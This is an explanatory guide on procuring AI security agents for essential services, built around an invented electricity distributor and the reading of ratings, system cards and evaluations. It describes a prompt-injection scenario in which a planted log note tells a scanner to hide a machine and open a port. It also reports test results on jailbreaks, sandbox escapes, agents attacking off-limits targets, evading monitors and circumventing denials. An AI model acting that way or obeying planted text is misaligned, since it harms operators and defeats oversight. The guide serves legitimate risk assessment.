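# Buying AI Security Tools: Using Preparedness Ratings, System Cards and Third-Party Evaluations to Assess Deployment Risk

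## What is being bought and what the buyer has to decide

AI security tools use an artificial intelligence model to find flaws in software and networks, sort alerts, write patches or change configurations. The newest run on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available. Many work as agents, meaning the model calls other software, reads the result and picks its next step, often with no person involved.

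AI developers are now marketing security tools to organisations that run essential services. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion in subsidised access to its security models and products, with priority for water and wastewater systems, electric grid operators, local governments and smaller banks. It also reports more than 35 products and services that partner companies have built on those models. A buyer has to judge a system that it did not build and mostly cannot inspect, and the seller may not have trained the model either. Much of the buyer's evidence comes from documents that others wrote for other purposes.

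### A purchase at an electricity distributor

Suppose a regional electricity distributor with a small security team is considering an AI agent. The distributor's systems include office computers, billing software that several generations of programmers have patched, and operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as relays and breakers. The agent scans for flaws, works out which ones an attacker could exploit, and proposes or applies a fix.

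The distributor is invented, but the product is close to what is on sale. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes two OpenAI tools. Red Team examines application source code, investigates possible attack paths and tests whether a patch blocks the exploit. Defense Factory traces flaws through the code and drafts patches, which engineers review and test before merging. The division of work between agents and engineers can change after purchase. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a Defense Factory as an operation in which teams "progressively automate more of the process".

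What the distributor is buying therefore depends on how much authority it gives the agent. If the agent reads a copy of the billing code and drafts patches for review, the likely failures are a leak of the code or a bad patch that the reviewer misses. If it probes the live network, it could crash an old controller that wasn't designed to handle unexpected traffic. If it changes relay settings without approval, a mistake could cut the power. A vendor might use the same model and the same sales presentation for all three arrangements.

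There is a good case for buying. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a review of 27 software projects by CERT-EU and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Software maintainers assessed 88 potential issues raised by AI models and confirmed that 95% were genuine. A small team that spends much of its time on false alarms would value that. However, the figure combines results from several models, and it measures only whether the reported flaws were real, not whether an agent damaged anything while looking for them.

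### Who stands between the model and the buyer

The distributor may buy directly from the developer, the company that trains the model. More often, an integrator builds a product on the model, and there may also be a cloud host that runs the model and a reseller that handles the sale. Each company sees a different part of the system, though one company can fill several of these roles.

| Party | What it does | What it is placed to know |
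|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model; sets its safeguards and access tiers | Results of capability and safeguard tests; patterns of misuse; coming model changes |
| Cloud host | Runs the model and carries requests to it | Which model version it serves; where data goes; how long it keeps logs |
| Integrator | Adds instructions, tools, connections and permissions | How the agent behaves inside the product; what it can touch |
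| Reseller | Sells and sometimes supports the product | Contract terms; seldom any test results of its own |
| Buyer | Runs the product on its own systems | Its network, its fallback arrangements and the cost of an outage |

What each party in the table knows matters less than what it doesn't know about the others' systems. A developer can test a model for months without learning that a particular distributor's billing server shares a password with its control room. The integrator may know exactly which commands its agent can issue but know little more than the public documents say about how the underlying model behaves under attack.

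OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), for example, names consultancies such as Accenture and KPMG and security companies such as Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks as partners that bring OpenAI's models into their own products and services. The approved partner keeps access to the underlying model and does not pass it to the customer. The partner and customer define the boundaries of each engagement together, and safeguards such as logging, monitoring and human oversight vary with the work. This arrangement keeps powerful models in fewer hands, as intended, but it also means that the distributor may have no account with the developer and may have to go through the partner for anything it needs to know about the model.

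### The evidence and the assessment

A **capability rating** is the level a developer assigns to a model under its preparedness framework, the published policy that sets capability thresholds and the safeguards each one triggers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, and applies them to cybersecurity among other fields. The rating describes what a model could do or help someone to do. OpenAI has placed both GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, and GPT-6 Cyber, the version trained for security work, at Critical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework, so a buyer needs to know which version a rating refers to.

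A **system card** is the developer's public report on a model's tests, safeguards and known limits, published at or near release. *GPT‑6 Cyber*, an OpenAI announcement, links to one, for example. A card gives far more detail than a rating, and a careful reader can often tell which safeguards were active in a test and where the model failed. But the developer chooses the tests and reports the results. The card also describes the model as the developer ran it, whereas the distributor will run an integrator's product with its own instructions and connections.

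A **third-party evaluation** is a test of a model or its safeguards by a body other than the developer, such as a government institute or a specialist firm. Developers also use these tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, lists them among the additional evidence the company considers when judging whether a model has crossed a threshold. A third-party test is not always useful to a given buyer. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the security company Frenos ran 16,980 tests of how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems but declined to name the models, so a distributor cannot match the results to the product it is considering.

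A **deployment risk assessment** is the buyer's own judgement about one configuration in the place where it will run. A configuration is the exact combination of model version, safeguards, access tier, interface, tools and permissions. The assessment sets out what could go wrong, how likely each failure is, how much harm it would do and whether anyone could reverse it. The buyer then takes account of the vendor's safeguards and its own, and decides whether it can accept the residual risk. Ratings, system cards and outside tests inform the assessment but do not replace it. The distributor has to supply the rest, because nobody further up the supply chain knows what happens when a particular substation loses power.

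### Dangerous in the wrong hands, or dangerous to the buyer

A buyer has to judge how likely the product is to harm them (the deployment question). Developers' frameworks mainly address how dangerous the model could be in the hands of someone who means harm (the misuse question).

The difference is clearest in the size of the harms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework aims to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The legal framework's threshold, as OpenAI states it, is lower and includes a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If the distributor's agent pushed a faulty configuration that blacked out 40,000 homes for two days, the company could face lawsuits, a regulator's inquiry and the loss of its management, and the event might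 still fall below both thresholds. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers smaller harms, but those harms do not determine the rating.

A model with a Critical rating may pose little risk to the buyer if it only reads an isolated copy of some code and returns suggestions, while a much weaker model with administrator rights over the control network may pose a great deal. A lower rating therefore does not guarantee a safer product, and a higher rating alone is not a reason to reject one.

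Some of a developer's tests are relevant to the deployment decision. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports a test that offered the model a service outside its scope, the set of systems and actions that the user has authorised. The model avoided exploiting that service in 99.93% of tests without deployment safety instructions and in 100% with them. The failure rate without the instructions was therefore seven in ten thousand. At that rate, a distributor that ran the agent a thousand times a month without the instructions would see an out-of-scope exploit about every six weeks. The rate is unlikely to carry over exactly, since a real network presents different opportunities to go out of scope and the integrator may write different instructions. It is still useful for a buyer to ask about this kind of figure, which a capability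 rating does not include.

Misuse still matters to an infrastructure operator, which is a likely target as well as a customer. In the Frenos study, the three best commercial models produced workable attack plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. Yeni Şafak also reports the study's limits: the researchers supplied the models with information, the settings were simulated, and some plans omitted critical steps or assumed access that the attacker would not have. Findings like these may be a reason to strengthen defences, but they do not show that any particular defensive product is safe to install.

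### Why security tools are a hard case

An AI tool that summarises meeting notes can work with few privileges and mostly harmless text, but a security tool usually needs broader access and has to process text that may be hostile. It needs to see source code, configurations and network layouts to find flaws, and it needs permission to make changes to fix them. An intruder who took control of it would learn the distributor's weaknesses and gain some of the means to exploit them.

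The agent also reads hostile material by design, which exposes it to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in that material to redirect what the AI does. The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as text in the same context, and has no fully reliable way to separate them. An attacker who controls one workstation at the distributor might write a log entry that looks like a note to the scanner, stating that the machine is a test system, that reports should omit it and that a certain firewall port should be open. If the agent collects the log and the model treats the note as an instruction, the agent carries it out with its own privileges, and the attacker doesn't need an administrator's password. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for cases where someone with few rights gets a trusted party with many rights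 to act for them.

Other AI products can lower this risk by avoiding untrusted sources, but a tool that inspects malware or investigates a break-in has to read what the attacker left behind. OpenAI recommends its Daybreak Blue access tier as a starting point for most defenders. CyberScoop lists malware analysis and incident response among the tier's uses and notes that it runs with lower cybersecurity safeguards than other commercially available models.

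The safeguards are lower because defenders need the same skills as attackers to find flaws, and a model that refuses to help with exploits is of limited use to a penetration tester. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of requests tied to advanced cybersecurity work, compared with 2% for the version behind Daybreak Blue and 1.5% for the ordinary GPT-5.6-Sol. A buyer therefore has to find out whether "lower safeguards" means a slight change or the removal of nearly all refusals. Removing refusals also removes one of the barriers between an injected instruction and a harmful act.

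A highly capable tool also puts the buyer's own barriers at risk. Help Net Security quotes Rob T. Lee of Dragos, an industrial security company, as saying that a frontier model on a mock power plant network found two zero-days, flaws previously unknown to defenders, in software that manages protective relay data. The distributor therefore has good reason both to want such a tool and to worry about where it connects. In OpenAI's controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other models also chained flaws together to escape isolated virtual environments and run code on the host computers. OpenAI used the findings to patch its systems, but the escapes still matter to buyers because most would use isolation as their first safeguard. The concern also extends beyond controlled tests, since OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

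### The joint guidance of May 2026

The most authoritative public advice on such purchases is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). It comes from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and was announced on 1 May (CISA, 2026). It groups the risks under five headings.

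- *Privilege*: an agent holds more access than its task requires, so that a single compromise spreads further.
- *Design and configuration*: the set-up is insecure from the start, for example because the system checks permissions once at start-up and never again.
- *Behaviour*: the agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it. An agent whose task is to maximise uptime might disable security updates to avoid reboots.
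- *Structure*: agents, tools and outside components depend on one another, and an error in one cascades through the others.
- *Accountability*: long chains of automated decisions and scattered logs make it hard to establish what caused an action.

Hardly any of this requires a frontier-level model. In one of the agencies' scenarios, someone outside the privileged IT group asks a patching agent to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. The buyer could have found this risk by reviewing the agent's permissions, but not from a capability rating.

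The agencies say organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They recommend deploying agents in phases and requiring human approval before any high-impact action. System designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. The agencies also describe input controls as only a partial mitigation for common risks to these systems, which is a reason to limit what a deceived agent could do as well as try to prevent the deception.

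A strict reading of this advice rules out much of what vendors now offer utilities, because an agent that changes settings on a grid operator's network is hard to describe as low-risk or non-sensitive. Vendors answer that waiting is dangerous too. OpenAI expects AI-enabled attacks to become far more widespread within months. It has a product to sell, but research reported in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) points the same way. The buyer can reconcile the two positions more easily by splitting the product into tasks. Having an agent review an isolated copy of the billing code, with engineers approving each patch, comes reasonably close to what the agencies advise, if the code holds no secrets. Letting the agent reconfigure relays would still go against the advice, since the threat of outside attacks doesn't make that any safer.

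The guidance is less useful for judging a vendor. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want vendors to test agents adversarially, log their actions by default and provide a way to roll back to a known-good version. For procurement, they point to CISA's documents on the software bill of materials (a list of a product's components) and recommend a trusted registry of third-party components and an approved list of tools and versions. These measures help a buyer establish what is in the product and where it came from. The guidance does not mention capability ratings or system cards, so the distributor gets no instructions for reading the documents a developer is most likely to provide.

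## How a capability rating is reached and what it tells a buyer

A capability rating is one word, and the distributor can do little with it without knowing how the developer reached it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a good example to trace from start to finish because the company has published the procedure and recently used it to place a model at the top level.

### From threat model to decision

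OpenAI starts with a threat model, which describes how an AI capability could lead to severe harm. It tracks a field only if it can identify a plausible route to that harm and measure the capability. The harm must also be immediate or irreversible, and people must not have been able to cause it in the same way, or as cheaply, with the tools of 2021. The three fields that currently qualify are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

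OpenAI then sets High and Critical thresholds in each field. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented new one. In cybersecurity, a High model removes a bottleneck that limits attackers today, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. A model is Critical if it can, with no person helping, find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal. Both conditions describe attacks, so they don't cover whether the model can write a working patch or leave a running system undisturbed.

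OpenAI's testers then try to get as much out of the model as a capable attacker could, so they use the highest settings, the best supporting software and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. They usually start with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached the capability level in question. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can add "deep dives", such as attacks staged by human experts or studies by outside evaluators. It treats every result as a lower bound, because better tools or more attempts might draw out more capability. The rating therefore describes the model at its most capable and least restrained, and customers seldom receive it in that condition.

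OpenAI staff compile the test scores into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group considers how sound the tests were and whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, a Safeguards Report describes the ways the harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work and the remaining risk. The group then recommends that OpenAI deploy the model, test the safeguards further or strengthen them.

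The group only advises, and OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without waiting for the group. A board committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. No outside body has a vote under the framework, though the group may ask independent experts for an opinion.

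A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI committed to "halt further development" until it had specified what safeguards at that level should look like. The framework allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker protections, provided that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, that OpenAI announces the change and that it remains more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had earlier said it would release nothing above "medium risk", and that the revision divided safety experts.

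This leaves the company a lot of discretion. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins et al., 2025) compares what the document permits with what it claims, and concludes that managing these risks takes more than industry self-regulation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and the Critical one extremely high, and finds it unclear how much assurance OpenAI would require of its safeguards against misuse. Buyers should take both points seriously, because the thresholds are broad descriptions and the seller's own employees decide whether a model meets them.

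### The case of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra less than a month after suspecting that the model had reached the Critical level. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule that level out. It had reached that view the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

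On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged its safeguards good enough for release. The release began two days later.

In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, and the example safeguards it published were for High models. The update did not come first, and it was still pending on 18 August, when OpenAI promised a broader approach in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI did delay parts of Astra's development and kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August. But the 2025 framework has no fixed list of safeguards for Critical models, so a buyer who hears that a product has "Critical-level safeguards" has to ask what they are.

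The rating was based on several kinds of test. One of them, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets towards running code of its choice. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that contamination may have inflated the score, meaning that Astra's training data may have included these flaws or their solutions. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one and exploited that instead.

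OpenAI therefore assembled a new internal set of 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra managed to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, which OpenAI rates High. It also used less computation, and it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. These results are better evidence than the perfect score, although a test on 20 flaws in one piece of software gives little evidence of how Astra would perform against, for example, relay controllers. OpenAI notes that the published results reflect Astra with Daybreak Blue access, so a customer on the default settings would not see the same performance.

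Another benchmark, SRE-Bench, tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code. Its 262 tasks come from 19 privately developed programs, so a model is less likely to score well from memory. Given four attempts at each task, Astra solved 99.2% and Sol 68.7%. On an internal set of 22 targets that resemble parts of OpenAI's isolation systems, Astra broke 10 and Sol broke one.

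The tests closest to the wording of the threshold used real, widely deployed products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and common research tools, then supervised it for safety without offering ideas. Astra produced a working attack against a hardened browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI withheld the product names and reported the flaws to the maintainers.

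Whether these results amount to "many" hardened critical systems is a matter of judgement. The supervised tests that OpenAI describes cover one browser and one operating system, and Irregular, an outside security firm, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target in its own tests. OpenAI based its decision on the evidence as a whole, as its framework allows. The decision looks sensible, because the model succeeded quickly and rating such a model too low would be much worse than rating it too high, though another panel with the same results might have waited for more evidence.

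### Ratings given as a precaution

Sometimes a developer assigns a rating because it cannot show that the model falls below the threshold, as OpenAI did when it rated Astra High in biology and chemistry. Astra scored 63.33% on 60 laboratory troubleshooting questions, below the indicative threshold of 80%, but it had refused many of them. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. Astra passed three of the four tests for the High level, though OpenAI suspects that two of those three have become too easy to be very informative. OpenAI decided to treat the model as High and said that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

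A biology rating matters little to a distributor that wants a vulnerability scanner, but the same practice affects cybersecurity ratings. For 25 days in August, OpenAI treated Astra as a possibly Critical model and applied many of the restrictions that a Critical rating implies, although it had not found the model to be Critical. This is a reasonable way to manage risk, but it means two models with the same rating may have very different evidence behind them. The buyer should therefore ask whether the developer concluded that the model had crossed the threshold or only failed to rule it out. The answer won't change the safeguards much, but it affects how much the buyer can learn from the rating about what the model can do.

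### Why ratings from different companies do not line up

A distributor that collects offers from several vendors will probably want to compare their ratings. The table draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.0, 2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3, 2025), Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (version 1.1, 2025) and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025). Companies revise these documents often, so the buyer should check for a later version before relying on any row.

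| Developer | Is there a cyber threshold? | Who decides? | What does crossing it trigger? | Does it bind the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No formal one; Anthropic assesses cyber capability separately | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No fixed response for cyber | Own policy; weakened its pledge to pause in February 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, based on how much the model would add to severe harm from major attacks | Internal governance bodies | A reviewed safety case before general release; stronger protection against theft of the model | Own policy, open to revision |
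| Meta | Yes, based on outcomes such as the automated compromise of a well-defended corporate network | Senior leadership | At High, no release until Meta reduces the risk; at Critical, a halt to development | Own policy, open to revision |
| xAI | No capability level; xAI sets limits on how often a model may answer dangerous requests | Internal risk owners | More safeguards before deployment | Own policy, open to revision |

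Anthropic's row shows how quickly the consequences of a threshold can change. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3.0 of its policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published roadmaps and risk reports, which may give customers more to read, but buyers who had counted on the pledge lost it even though the product had not changed.

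Legal duties now apply alongside these policies but do not fully replace them. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current law. Those practices are voluntary, so a buyer that needs one of them to continue would have to get it into a contract.

"Critical" also means different things in different frameworks. OpenAI rated Astra Critical but released it because it believed its safeguards had reduced the risk enough. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model is Critical if the company cannot adequately reduce the risk, and development stops. OpenAI rates what a model could do before safeguards, while Meta also considers the risk that remains after them. The same model could therefore be Critical under one framework and acceptable for release under the other, even if both companies agreed on every test result.

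xAI's limits concern how a model responds to dangerous requests, so a very capable model could meet them by refusing reliably. A powerful model from Anthropic may have no cyber rating because the company's policy sets no formal cyber threshold. Even companies with similar thresholds choose their own tests and put different amounts of effort into them. Buyers therefore can't use a table of company ratings to rank models, because a ranking would require the same tests, run in the same way on each model.

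### What a buyer can infer

Developers can reasonably argue that ratings help customers. OpenAI said it disclosed its early doubts about Astra so that the public and the security community would know about a possible shift in capabilities, and operators of essential services benefit from hearing early that attackers may soon have better tools. For major releases, OpenAI also commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the results in each tracked field and the reasons for its decision, along with details of safeguards for models above the High threshold, though it may redact some of this. A rating can also change what a company does. In August, it slowed Astra's development at considerable cost. A vendor with no such procedure might have seen the same test results and released the model anyway.

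The distributor can infer from a High or Critical cyber rating that the developer thinks the model could do serious damage if an attacker gained control of it or if it acted without authority. The distributor should plan how to isolate the tool and protect its credentials with that risk in mind.

The distributor can also expect safeguards. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, refuses more requests from accounts it considers risky, and runs monitors that can stop the model when it appears to exceed its instructions. The company warns that these checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive work and long-running tasks. When a monitor intervenes in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may be able to review the action and continue. Through the API, which many integrators use, the task stops. Stopping halfway through a change to a live control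 system could leave the equipment in a state that nobody planned, which is more serious than losing an afternoon to an interrupted code review, so the distributor should find out how the product recovers.

A Critical rating is also likely to limit access. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that when OpenAI released the model on 5 November, only selected customers in OpenAI's Daybreak Red tier could use it at first. On the same day, the company opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber, rated High, to everyone in that tier. A buyer who sees "Critical" in a proposal should check that the vendor has access now and can keep it for the length of the contract.

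The rating does not show whether a model is reliable. A model can produce a remarkable exploit on its fifth attempt and still misread a routine configuration file, and a benchmark that gives full credit for one success in five attempts would not record the four failures. The rating also does not show whether the model is fit for the task, because the tests behind a cyber rating mostly reward breaking software, while the distributor wants its software repaired without interrupting supply. Safety in the buyer's own network is even further from what the developer measured, since OpenAI ran its supervised tests in a laboratory where crashing a target did no harm.

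Newer procedures may narrow some of these gaps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) described separate safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers. It also described safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. At each stage, OpenAI considers whether its protections suit the access the model has. This is closer to what a buyer needs to know than whether the model crosses a capability threshold, but OpenAI considers the access it allows customers in general, not a particular buyer's deployment.

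### Higher and lower ratings as buying signals

A Critical rating is, to a limited extent, a sign of quality. A model that can break into a hardened browser unaided can probably also find the holes in a billing system. CNA reports that GPT-6 Cyber helped develop exploits for 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, and a buyer whose main problem is undiscovered flaws in well-tested software may benefit from that level of ability.

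The advantage may disappear in more ordinary defensive work. OpenAI tested how often Sol and Astra completed security tasks under Daybreak Blue. Both completed 100% of the tasks that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws, although one model is rated High and the other Critical. Sol completed 90% of the tasks that involved building a proof of concept, a demonstration that a flaw is exploitable, and Astra completed 92%. The gap was wider for simulated attacks on a client's systems, where Sol completed 66% and Astra 76.9%. OpenAI designed these tests mainly to check that safeguards did not block useful work, and a test on which both models score 100% cannot show which writes the better patch. Astra may well be faster or more thorough, but a vendor who claims so should be able to demonstrate it on the kind of code the distributor runs.

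A model with a higher rating can be less useful to a buyer. Without Daybreak Blue, Astra completed 2.4% of the proof-of-concept tasks and Sol completed 5%. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* also describes a broadly released version of Astra that reviews and patches code but refuses to build proofs of concept. A distributor that needs them to decide which flaws to fix first would do better with Sol, rated High, under suitable access than with Astra, rated Critical, on default settings. Models with the same rating can also differ in capability. GPT-6 Cyber and Astra are both rated Critical, but Help Net Security reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Cyber did better on most cybersecurity tasks.

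It is also a mistake to take a lower rating, or none, as reassurance. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test that gave models very hard security tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. With production safeguards off, Sol, the lower-rated model, tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This difference matters a great deal to anyone connecting an agent to a live network. The test was a simulation in which the models had instructions to develop exploits, so it does not predict how often Sol would try to attack off-limits systems at a utility. OpenAI also found Astra better able to hide what it is doing from monitors that read its reasoning, so Astra is not safer in every respect.

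A missing rating is even harder to interpret. The developer may have no cyber threshold, may not have tested the model, or may have tested it without publishing the results. The model may also derive from another one. OpenAI ordinarily requires no further safeguards for a model compressed or fine-tuned from one below the High threshold, unless it has reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. This is a sensible use of testers' time, but fine-tuning can change how an agent behaves without improving its hacking ability. If the vendor offers the distributor a small, unrated model as the cautious choice, the distributor still needs to see how often that model exceeds its instructions and how many of its patches break something.

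## How to read a system card as evidence

Before the distributor gives an agent access to its network, it needs to know how often the agent exceeds its instructions, obeys a planted command or claims to have finished work it hasn't done. Capability ratings don't cover these failures, and system cards cover only some of them, often with a single percentage whose meaning depends on how the developer ran the test.

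### How a card is put together

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra opens with a seven-point summary and short accounts of the model's training and internal use. Most of the rest is test results. The first of these cover harmful requests, resistance to attack, health advice, factual errors, alignment (whether the model acts as its users and developer intend) and how well monitors can follow what it does. The capability tests behind the Critical rating come next, then the safeguards, then appendices on related products. A utility can skip the pages on health advice and teenage users. The parts it needs are spread across the card, and each kind of result raises a different question.

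| Kind of result | Where it is in the Astra card | What to ask before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Robustness | Were the product's other safeguards on or off? |
| Resistance to prompt injection | Robustness | Did the model train against the same attacker, and how many attempts did the attacker get? |
| Respect for scope | Alignment | What counted as a failure? |
| Destructive actions | Alignment | Did the agent have the same instructions as the product on offer? |
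| Honesty about completed work | Alignment | Did the testers pick tasks that invite false reports? |
| Monitoring | Safeguards | Does it cover the interface that the integrator uses? |
| Stated limitations | Throughout | Does the limitation apply to the buyer's own use? |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers similar ground in more than 200 pages. The two names refer to one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable is on general release, while Mythos is for vetted users and has looser restrictions in fields such as cybersecurity. Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and suggests patches, also runs on Mythos and is available to any Claude Enterprise customer. The Mythos results are therefore the relevant ones for a distributor considering Claude Security.

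In each part of the card, Anthropic states which form of the model it tested. In the summary it describes Mythos as having "more permissive safeguards", but in the passage on test methods it says Mythos has none. Perhaps Anthropic switched the safeguards off for testing. The buyer should ask whether it did, because the answer determines how well the results apply to the product.

In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Google's late-2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro was brief and withheld results. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 ran to 150 pages, though thezvi noted that Anthropic withheld some results too. A short card may follow extensive testing or very little. A buyer offered a product built on a Gemini model should ask for the current card and for any safety report published separately.

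### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks matter to the distributor because a disgruntled employee, or an intruder with a stolen login, could try one on a tool that already has information about the network's weaknesses. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreak prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

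OpenAI tested the model alone, without the classifiers and other safeguards that screen conversations in its products. Fewer attacks should succeed against the finished product, but the score doesn't show how many fewer. The comparison also favours Astra, because attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to do badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. That half is a fairer test of how Astra handles unfamiliar attacks, but the 91.5% score covers both halves.

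OpenAI also gives 95% confidence intervals, which show how far chance alone might have moved each score. They run from 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and from 53.9% to 64.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The intervals are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Their width suggests the test used a few hundred prompts, which is enough to compare two models but too few to find rare failures.

A high refusal score can also mean that a model refuses too much. On the same test, the small, cheap GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5% of the prompts, while the more capable GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI suggests that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. Anthropic likewise expects Fable 5.1's classifiers to keep blocking some harmless security work. A defender should read the jailbreak score together with whatever the developer publishes about wrongly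 refused requests.

Real attackers try again when a prompt fails, so OpenAI ran a second test in which the attacker reads each answer and adjusts its approach over several turns. The model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every one of a set number of attempts. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, against attackers quite different from those in its training. This test is more relevant than the first for a buyer worried about a persistent attacker.

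The prompt-injection results show how much the number of attempts matters. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's own test, averaged over single queries, while the security firm Gray Swan estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed. The two tests also used different attacks. OpenAI's test used GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI had also trained Astra against, so the score shows that Astra learned to resist GPT-Red but is weaker evidence that it would resist people who use other methods.

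Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on an external prompt-injection benchmark, and OpenAI makes the same claim for Astra. Each company is comparing its model with its own earlier ones, so the claims don't help the distributor choose between Mythos 5.1 and Astra.

### Scope, damage and honest reporting

OpenAI ran several tests of whether its models stay within scope, and the results varied widely. One test uses Auto-review, a Codex feature in which a second model checks risky commands and can block them. The test starts just after the reviewer blocks a command. The agent fails if it retries a similar command or exploits a gap in the set-up to get around the reviewer. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying, and Astra never failed. OpenAI built this test after Astra had finished training, so it cannot have been part of Astra's training.

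Another test puts the barrier in the working environment, for example as an "access denied" error. Astra looked for a way around the barrier in 19% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 64%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had turned off system-level controls that would probably have stopped many of the attempts, so the 19% rate is a poor forecast of what would happen at a utility. But it shows that Astra may try to get past an error message, even though it never defied the reviewer. The distributor should make sure that the agent can't reach the control network after a request is denied, even if it keeps trying.

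OpenAI measured destructive actions in simulated office software, including email, project management and sales tools. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy, meaning instructions that tell the agent when to stop and ask the user.

| Share of runs with the outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
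|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
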